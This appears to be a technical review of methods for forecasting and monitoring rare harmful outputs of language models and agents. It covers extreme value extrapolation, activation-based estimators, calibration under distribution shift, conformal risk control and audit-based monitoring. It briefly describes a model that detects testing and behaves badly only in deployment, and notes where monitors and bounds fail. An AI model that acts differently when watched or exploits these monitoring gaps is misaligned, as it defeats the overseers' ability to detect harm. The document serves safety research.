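Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small set of test prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt in a much larger deployment. They estimated the probability p that each test prompt produces a specified harmful output, then converted it to a score that rises with p:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

For each score, they calculated the fraction of prompts that scored at least that high, and plotted the logarithm of this fraction against the score. According to extreme value theory, the upper end of such a plot is close to a straight line for many distributions, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. Their forecast for the riskiest of n prompts is the score at which the line reaches a fraction of 1/n.

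For example, suppose that in a set of 1,000 test prompts, the riskiest 1% have probabilities of at least one in a million and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the line stays straight, −ln p falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
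|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

The last two rows are forecasts that depend heavily on a few test prompts. If the riskiest 0.1% started at 1 in 20,000 instead, a line through the same two points would forecast 1 in 160 for 100,000 prompts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3 and 3.5 models, using prompts another model had written to extract dangerous chemical and biological information. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling and judging whole replies. From 100 to 1,000 test prompts, they forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, an extrapolation of up to about three orders of magnitude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when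 extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000.

The mean error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the test prompts was too low 72% of the time and had a mean error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, the straight-line method had a mean error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities there were much higher.

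The total risk depends on all the prompts, not just the riskiest one. If 100,000 prompts each had a one-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, there would be an 86% chance of at least one, although no single prompt would look dangerous. Jones and colleagues also used 1,000 test prompts to forecast this combined probability, with a mean error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

All these forecasts assume that the line stays straight beyond the data and that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The first assumption can fail even without a shift. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 comes from attackers whose method works half the time. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 test prompts include none of these, and in that case the forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be 1 in 60. Deployment would contain about ten of the attackers' prompts, each with a 1 in 2 chance of succeeding.

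A larger test set would eventually include such prompts if the attackers were already active when the data was collected, but not if they appear only after release. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts, and they point out that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Their forecast applies to a larger sample from the test distribution, so developers need to refit the line to new prompts after a shift.

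### Estimates from a model's internal activations

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability of an output too rare to sample, given a model and a precisely defined distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton used tiny language models with one, two or four layers. They chose events in which a particular token (a word or part of a word) became the model's top choice to come next, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually estimate the probability as zero.

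Some of their methods applied importance sampling to inputs, searching for ones that produced the target token and reweighting them. Others used the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its output. The main activation method recorded the activations for 65,536 inputs, split each set into two uncorrelated parts and recombined the parts in every pairing, which gave about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate was the share of these that produced the target token.

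The recombination method does not require finding an input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton illustrate why this matters with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code derived from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular code, but anyone can easily estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. Uncorrelated parts may still be related, for instance if both tend to be extreme for the same inputs.

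Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's experiments, but they scored the methods after adjusting the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. The adjustment also replaced zeros with positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates on the same benchmark, using their Shifted-Power Bregman loss to handle zeros, and fixed an error in the code for the recombination method. In this comparison, the input searches often returned zero for the rarest events and had the highest average losses. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

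Parulekar and Liu proposed a third method, which reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with 2,000 activations, ranks them by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice, and keeps the closest 40%. It copies these until there are 2,000 again and varies the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the cut-off. It repeats the process until the target token is the top choice, then multiplies the fractions kept at each stage to estimate the probability. A one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 stages, because 0.4 to the power of 23 is roughly one in a billion.

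Which activation method is better depends on how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. The table gives each method's average loss over eight types of input. Lower is better, and losses are comparable only when the penalty is the same.

| Model | Equal costs: recombination | Equal costs: stages | Underestimates cost more: recombination | Underestimates cost more: stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
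| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

The staged method did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, although its advantage was small for the two-layer model and shrank when Parulekar and Liu removed events with unreliable reference probabilities. When underestimates were penalized more, its occasional severe underestimates outweighed its better accuracy elsewhere. It also took several hundred times as long to run.

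The recombination method tends to overestimate, so a developer who mainly fears missed harms might prefer it, but that tendency is not a dependable safety margin. On inputs made of random hexadecimal characters, the method's average loss on the two-layer model was about 14,600 in the setting where underestimates were penalized more heavily, and only severe underestimates can produce a loss that large.

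Parulekar and Liu ran each of the two activation methods five times per token, and random differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error. A method can therefore give nearly the same answer every time and still be wrong by orders of magnitude.

Much of the staged method's error on difficult inputs seems to come from the shape it assumes for the distribution of activations. Parulekar and Liu tested this with 12 tokens on the hexadecimal inputs. When they assumed normal distributions, the method underestimated 11 of the 12 probabilities by a factor of at least 1,000. With their usual heavier-tailed distributions, it underestimated only one by that much, and with even heavier tails, none. Tail estimates from this method, like those from a recalibration map, depend on a shape that ordinary data barely constrain.

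The activation methods approximate the activations that a chosen set of inputs produces, and some of the artificial activations may not correspond to any possible input. After a shift, developers would have to record activations from the new inputs and repeat the estimate, though they would not need to find a harmful example first. Researchers would have to show that the methods work on far larger models and on whole sequences of actions, because these experiments covered only single tokens in models with up to four layers.

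### Test inputs that cover deployment

Wu and Hilton were interested in rare outputs partly because a shift can make them common. They give the example of a model that looks for signs that it is being tested and behaves badly only in deployment. To detect this, they suggest a distribution of test inputs "wide enough" to give some probability to anything the model could encounter after release.

Such a distribution can give a bound that holds after covariate shift. Suppose every input is at least c times as likely in the test distribution as in deployment, where c is a small fraction. Harmful inputs can then be at most 1/c times as common in deployment, so

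$$\text{deployment harm rate}\le\frac{\text{test harm rate}}{c}$$

If c is one in 1,000, a test rate of one in a billion guarantees a deployment rate of at most one in a million. The guarantee fails under conditional shift because it requires a given input to be equally likely to lead to harm in both settings.

The test distribution also has to include many strange inputs, and some may cause harm by accident. This would raise the test rate and make the bound useless, so Wu and Hilton say the method needs a definition of catastrophe too strict for a model to meet by accident. Developers would also have to choose c for inputs they have never seen. If they could only be confident that c was at least one in a million, then guaranteeing a deployment rate of one in a million would require a test rate of one in a trillion, which is a thousand times lower than the rarest probability in Wu and Hilton's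 benchmark.

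## Correcting, bounding and monitoring tail probabilities in deployment

Once an agent is in use, its developers have plenty of deployment data, almost all of it unlabelled. They can use these data to correct the forecasts, stop relying on forecasts below a certain level, or count the harms directly. Corrections need the fewest labels but depend on the strongest assumptions.

### Re-estimating the base rate without labels

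If only the base rate has changed, adding one constant to every log-odds corrects the forecasts, as it does for an enriched evaluation set. To do this, developers have to estimate the new base rate without labels. Expectation maximisation (EM) does so by repeating two steps. It corrects every forecast using the current estimate of the base rate, then takes the average corrected forecast as the next estimate.

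In the earlier example of a tenfold rise in harmful actions, the review queue grew from 10,000 to about 28,000 a day. Averaging the original forecasts raises the estimated base rate from 2.0 to 5.6 in ten thousand. Further rounds raise it to about 20 in ten thousand, the correct rate, where it settles.

Popordanoska and colleagues note that EM assumes calibrated forecasts, while methods based on a confusion matrix do not. Those methods use the estimator's error rates in evaluation to work out the base rate from the share of actions it flags:

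$$\text{base rate}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{true-positive rate}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

In the running example, the estimator sends 0.1% of all actions to review. If the forecasts are right, these include 99.5% of the harmful actions and 0.08% of the harmless ones, and the formula gives the correct base rate of two in ten thousand. Random variation in the length of the review queue changes this estimate by only about 5% from day to day, so developers already have enough unlabelled data.

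The result is much more sensitive to the assumption that harmless actions look the same as before. Suppose users take up unusual but harmless work, and the share of harmless actions sent to review rises from 8 to 10 in 10,000. The estimated base rate doubles, although the number of harms hasn't changed. The correction then raises the forecast for reviewed actions from 0.2 to 0.33, and for routine actions from one in a million to two in a million. If the estimated base rate is wrong by some factor, the tail probabilities are wrong by almost the same factor.

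The estimate can also miss a real increase. If the dangerous actions hidden among the routine ones rise from 20 to 2,000 a day, the review queue stays the same length, so neither method updates its estimate of the base rate and the tail forecast remains a hundred times too low.

Podkopaev and Ramdas prove a bound on the error that remains after such a correction, summed over the two outcomes. One term of the bound is 2κ times the summed error in the evaluation frequencies. Each class has a ratio of its share of deployment to its share of the evaluation data, and κ is the larger ratio divided by the smaller. Going from a half-harmful labelled set to a base rate of two in ten thousand makes κ about 5,000. If the measured harm frequency in a bin is off by 0.0001, the summed error is 0.0002 and this term alone is about 2. The summed error after correction can never exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative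 even if the developers know the new base rate exactly.

Labels from the review queue can show that a correction has gone wrong. In the example with unusual harmless work, the corrected forecast implies that 33% of the reviewed actions are harmful, but only 17% are. A hundred labels would usually reveal this difference, but they would not reveal a change confined to the routine actions.

### Reweighting the evaluation cases

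Under covariate shift, developers can refit the recalibration map after giving each evaluation case x the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{probability of }x\text{ in deployment}}{\text{probability of }x\text{ in evaluation}}$$

With exact weights, the weighted loss on evaluation cases has the same expected value as the loss in deployment. Developers usually estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from evaluation inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and assigns an input probability c of coming from deployment, that input's weight is c/(1 − c).

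The method only works if the evaluation data include inputs like those in deployment. If few do, those few carry most of the weight, and the effective sample size shows how much information is left:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 100 of 10,000 labelled actions have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size is about 102.

At a harm rate of one in a million, developers would need about 10 million labelled routine actions to expect ten harms. If the weights reduced the effective sample size to a tenth, developers would need about 100 million for the same precision. In the running example, the labelled set contains no routine actions, so developers can't reweight it to estimate how often routine actions cause harm.

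Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested reweighting and several alternatives on language models that act as judges. Each of 13 judges gave a probability that a small model's answer to a question was correct. The questions came from eight domains, including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension, with 40 in each. Afrin and Shihab fitted a recalibration map on 24 questions from one domain and tested it on 24 from another. They ran 1,176 such transfers across all judges and two sets of answers. The table covers the main 448, which used eight judges. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement over the judge's raw probabilities.

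| Method | Mean change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same, with importance weights | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same, with EM base-rate correction | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling from another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling on 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

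The weights made no difference because the domains barely overlapped, so the classifier could tell almost perfectly which domain a question came from. Afrin and Shihab also capped the largest weights, which left all the weights nearly equal, with a median effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24. A developer who checked only the effective sample size would have thought the reweighting had worked. A classifier that separates evaluation data from deployment data almost perfectly is a better sign that reweighting has failed.

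Reweighting worked where its assumptions held. In an artificial covariate shift with overlapping inputs, it lowered the mean Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, which was as good as the score with exact weights. EM also helped under an artificial label shift. On the real transfers, EM was run on only 16 unlabelled scores, so noise may explain some of the harm it did.

Recalibrating on another domain worked less well for better judges. Platt scaling fitted on another domain made 55% of transfers worse for four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score by 0.052 on average. When Platt scaling used 16 labels from the new domain, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 0.052 on average and made no transfer worse. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only frontier model in the audit.

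These scores are averages over questions that the small models often got wrong, so they don't measure what happens to tail probabilities. Sixteen labels are enough to adjust a temperature when both outcomes are common, but the chance that any of 16 routine actions causes harm is only about 1 in 60,000.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain from unlabelled data alone without assumptions about how the outcomes depend on the inputs. In their proof, two domains have identical inputs and scores, but the true probability is 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other. Any forecast is wrong by at least 1/4 in one of them. If the two probabilities were one in a million and one in ten thousand, the forecast with the smallest worst-case error, measured as a ratio, would be one in 100,000, which is wrong by a factor of ten in both.

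Importance weights become unstable when some inputs are far more common in deployment than in evaluation. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, propose a method for covariate shift that doesn't use these weights. They prove that a score means the same thing before and after the shift if and only if the inputs that receive it have the same average true probability in both cases. They add an output layer that estimates each input's true probability. They then train the classifier so that, among inputs with similar scores, the average estimate differs less between evaluation and deployment. The method needs deployment inputs but not their labels.

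They trained image classifiers on two collections of handwritten or printed digits and tested them on a third. In the hardest case, where the third collection was photographs of house numbers, the method reduced the ECE of LeNet-5, a small network, from 61.9% to 21.5%. The best competing method reduced it to 23.7%, and calibration with labels from the third collection reduced it to 1.0%.

The training penalty has the same weakness as ECE. It averages differences in probability, so a large relative error in the tail barely changes it. The extra layer would also have to estimate the risk of routine actions from labelled data in which almost none of those actions cause harm.

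### Floors, upper bounds and abstention

Developers who can't correct a tail probability can set a floor at the lowest probability their labels support. In the running example, the observed score range ends at 0.01, so they could raise every lower forecast to 0.01. They would then have to send all 9,990,000 routine actions to review, whether an action's threshold was one in a thousand or three in a million. The reviews would cost $3 each, or about $30 million a day, which is as much as the actions are worth.

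Developers can lower the floor by labelling a random sample of routine actions. If none of the n labelled actions is harmful, they can use 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful actions, as the new floor.

| Harmless routine actions labelled | Floor | Extra daily reviews, threshold 1 in 1,000 | Extra daily reviews, threshold 3 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 9,990,000 | 9,990,000 |
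| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 9,990,000 |
| 50,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 0 | 9,990,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 0 | 0 |

A million labels would cost $3 million, a tenth of the price of reviewing everything for one day. But even if the forecast of one in a million is correct, there is only a 37% chance that none of the million actions is harmful. A single harm would raise the bound to 4.7 in a million and send all the routine actions with the stricter threshold to review. With 3 million labels, the developers could find up to three harms and still meet that threshold, so their chance of meeting it would rise to about 65%.

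The developers could also apply the stricter threshold only to actions that could cause $1 million in harm. If these made up 1% of the routine actions, the queue would grow from 10,000 to 109,900 a day while they collected labels.

The bound holds only if the developers choose the rule before they count the harms. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, recommends fixing the rule on one set of data and auditing it on a separate random set. Exact binomial bounds then apply to any error rate specified in advance. If developers instead calculate 95% bounds for 20 separate groups of actions and report the lowest, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 64%.

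The bound doesn't cover a later shift either. The new kind of action described earlier would raise the harm rate to eleven in a million, well above a floor of three in a million. The only reliable sign of such a shift is an excess of harms among newly labelled actions.

Abstention means withholding an action when the evidence is too weak, and it has a minimum cost. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if the base rate μ is higher than the target α for actions that run, any method must withhold at least this share of actions:

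$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With a base rate of two in ten thousand and a target of one in a million, an estimator that identified harmful actions perfectly would have to withhold about 2,000 actions a day. Any other estimator would have to withhold more. The one in the running example withholds 10,000 to reach the same target, assuming its forecasts are right.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold from labelled cases so that the expected loss stays below a target. *CORA* uses it to set the highest risk score at which an action may run. Let L_i(τ) be 1 if calibration action i is harmful and has a risk score of at most τ, and 0 otherwise. With n labelled actions and a target of α, the method picks the highest threshold τ for which

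$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\tau)+1\right)\le\alpha$$

The added 1 counts the next action as a harm, because its outcome is unknown. Even if no labelled action causes a loss, 1/(n + 1) must be no larger than α. A target of one in a million therefore needs at least 999,999 labelled actions. One experiment in *CORA* used 1,075 labelled cases and a target of 5%, which allowed up to 52 harmful actions to run. The lowest target those cases could support is 1 in 1,076.

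The minimum is also unlikely to be enough. If the routine actions in the running example cause harm at a rate of exactly one in a million, 999,999 random actions have a 63% chance of including at least one routine harm. The method would then lower the threshold and block every routine action. With 10 million labelled actions, it would allow up to nine routine harms, but about ten would occur on average, so it would still block the routine actions slightly more than half the time. If the developers relaxed the target to two in a million with the same sample size, the method would allow up to 19 harms and would almost never block the routine actions.

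This guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets developers might have drawn. Kotte studies a stricter guarantee, under which the chosen threshold meets the target with a stated probability. The table shows how many allowed actions developers would need to observe, with none harmful, to be 90% confident that the rate of harm at one fixed threshold is at most one in a million.

| Method | Harmless actions needed |
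|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound | 1.5 trillion |
| Empirical Bernstein bound | 7.0 million |
| Betting test | at least 4.6 million |
| Exact binomial bound | 2.3 million |

The Hoeffding bound needs so many observations because it doesn't account for how little the outcomes vary when harm is rare. The betting test starts with an imaginary stake and increases it by at most half of α after each harmless action. Developers can accept the threshold once the stake has grown tenfold.

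All these guarantees assume that the labelled actions are representative. Conformal risk control relies on exchangeability, which means the labelled actions and the next one are equally likely to have occurred in any order. The next action is then no more likely to be harmful than any of the labelled ones. An enriched evaluation set breaks this assumption from the start, and a new kind of action that appears after calibration breaks it later.

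*CORA* adjusts for shift by weighting calibration cases by app. Each weight is the app's share of deployment traffic divided by its share of the calibration data, with a cap on extreme values. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), the original paper on the method, shows that weights preserve the guarantee if they are known exactly and have a known maximum, but leaves estimated weights for later work. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the weighted approach to losses that can rise as well as fall when the threshold changes. Both papers multiply the largest possible loss by the largest weight in the threshold rule. If the largest weight is 10, the added 1 in the rule becomes 10, and a target of one in a million needs at least 9,999,999 labelled actions. Capping the weights lowers this number, but the weighted data then no longer match deployment.

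Experiments with much higher targets show how the method can fail. Kotte calibrated thresholds for tasks such as extracting names from text, then applied them to other data sets where the base error rate exceeded the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. An adaptive version, which adjusts the threshold after each observed error, did no better on these transfers, although it worked well under gradual change. A monitor that was given all the correct answers certified none of the 16 transfers.

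*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) put test questions in deliberately unfavourable orders. Conformal risk control exceeded its risk target in 4 of 16 settings. A method designed to remain valid at every point in the sequence never exceeded its target, but it let no answers through in 9 settings. It also had an exact check of every answer, which developers of general-purpose agents rarely have.

A valid threshold can still allow risk to concentrate in one field. In an example from *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), an agent pays an invoice, and the overall loss can stay within budget even though the recipient or account field exceeds its own limit. The paper therefore sets a separate threshold and budget for each type of field. Four separate targets of one in a million would each need at least 999,999 labelled cases. If the thresholds stay fixed after a shift, the paper reports only how often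 they met the budget and claims no guarantee.

### Observed and expected harms

Developers can also check a tail forecast by auditing a random sample of the actions that run without review. Suppose the forecast is one harm per million actions, and auditors check 1% of 10 million daily actions, or about 100,000. If the forecast is right, they find one harm every ten days on average. If the true rate is ten times as high, they find an average of one a day.

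One harm is weak evidence against the forecast, since a harm will eventually occur even if the forecast is right. The table shows three possible rules for raising an alarm.

| Rule | Chance of detecting a tenfold rise | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more harms in 3 days | 58% | 0.4% |
| 3 or more harms in 5 days | 88% | 1.4% |
| 5 or more harms in 10 days | 97% | 0.4% |

Over ten days at the higher rate, about 1,000 harmful actions run without review, and the auditors see about ten of them. A running test usually detects the rise sooner. Developers start with a ratio of 1, multiply it by ten for each harm found and divide it by about 2.5 for each day that passes. After a tenfold rise, the ratio reaches 100 in about four days on average. If the forecast is right, the ratio has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The ratio shrinks during quiet periods, so a rise that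 begins months after launch takes longer to detect. Restarting the test regularly avoids this delay but adds false alarms.

Smaller rises take far longer to detect. The auditors would need about seven months to detect a doubling with 95% probability and a 1% chance of a false alarm. A doubling is enough to bring the company that can tolerate only 20 unreviewed harms a day to its limit.

Reports from users and staff cover all the traffic, so they can reveal a change much sooner. If people reported every harm, the daily count would jump from about ten to about 100, and the developers would notice on the first day. But when people report only some harms, the ratio of observed to expected harms is too low:

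$$\frac{\text{reported harms}}{\text{expected harms}}=\frac{\text{true harm rate}}{\text{forecast}}\times\text{share of harms reported}$$

Suppose developers forecast ten harms a day, but the true rate is 100 a day and people report only one harm in ten. The developers will receive ten reports a day, so the forecast will appear correct.

Comparing reports with earlier reports avoids this problem as long as people report the same share of harms. If they report one in ten, and harms rise from ten a day to 100, reports rise from one a day to ten. But a shift can bring harms people are less likely to notice. Suppose the new kind of action adds 100 harms a day and people report only 1% of them. Reports rise from one a day to two, while harms rise from ten to 110. Some harms also come to light late, such as a deleted backup that nobody misses until they try to restore it.

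The random audit can correct for missing reports, because the reporting rate can be estimated from the share of audited harms that people also reported. This is slow when harms are rare. At a rate of one in a million, the auditors need about 100 days to find ten harms, or 200 days if they overlook half of the harms in their sample. Overlooking half also doubles the time they need to detect a tenfold rise.

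Auditors need far fewer labels if they label only a suspect kind of action, but they first have to know which kind to suspect. The classifier that distinguishes deployment from evaluation inputs can help them find actions unlike those in the evaluation data, even when it shows that reweighting won't work. The random audit is still necessary to find harms among actions that resemble the evaluation data.
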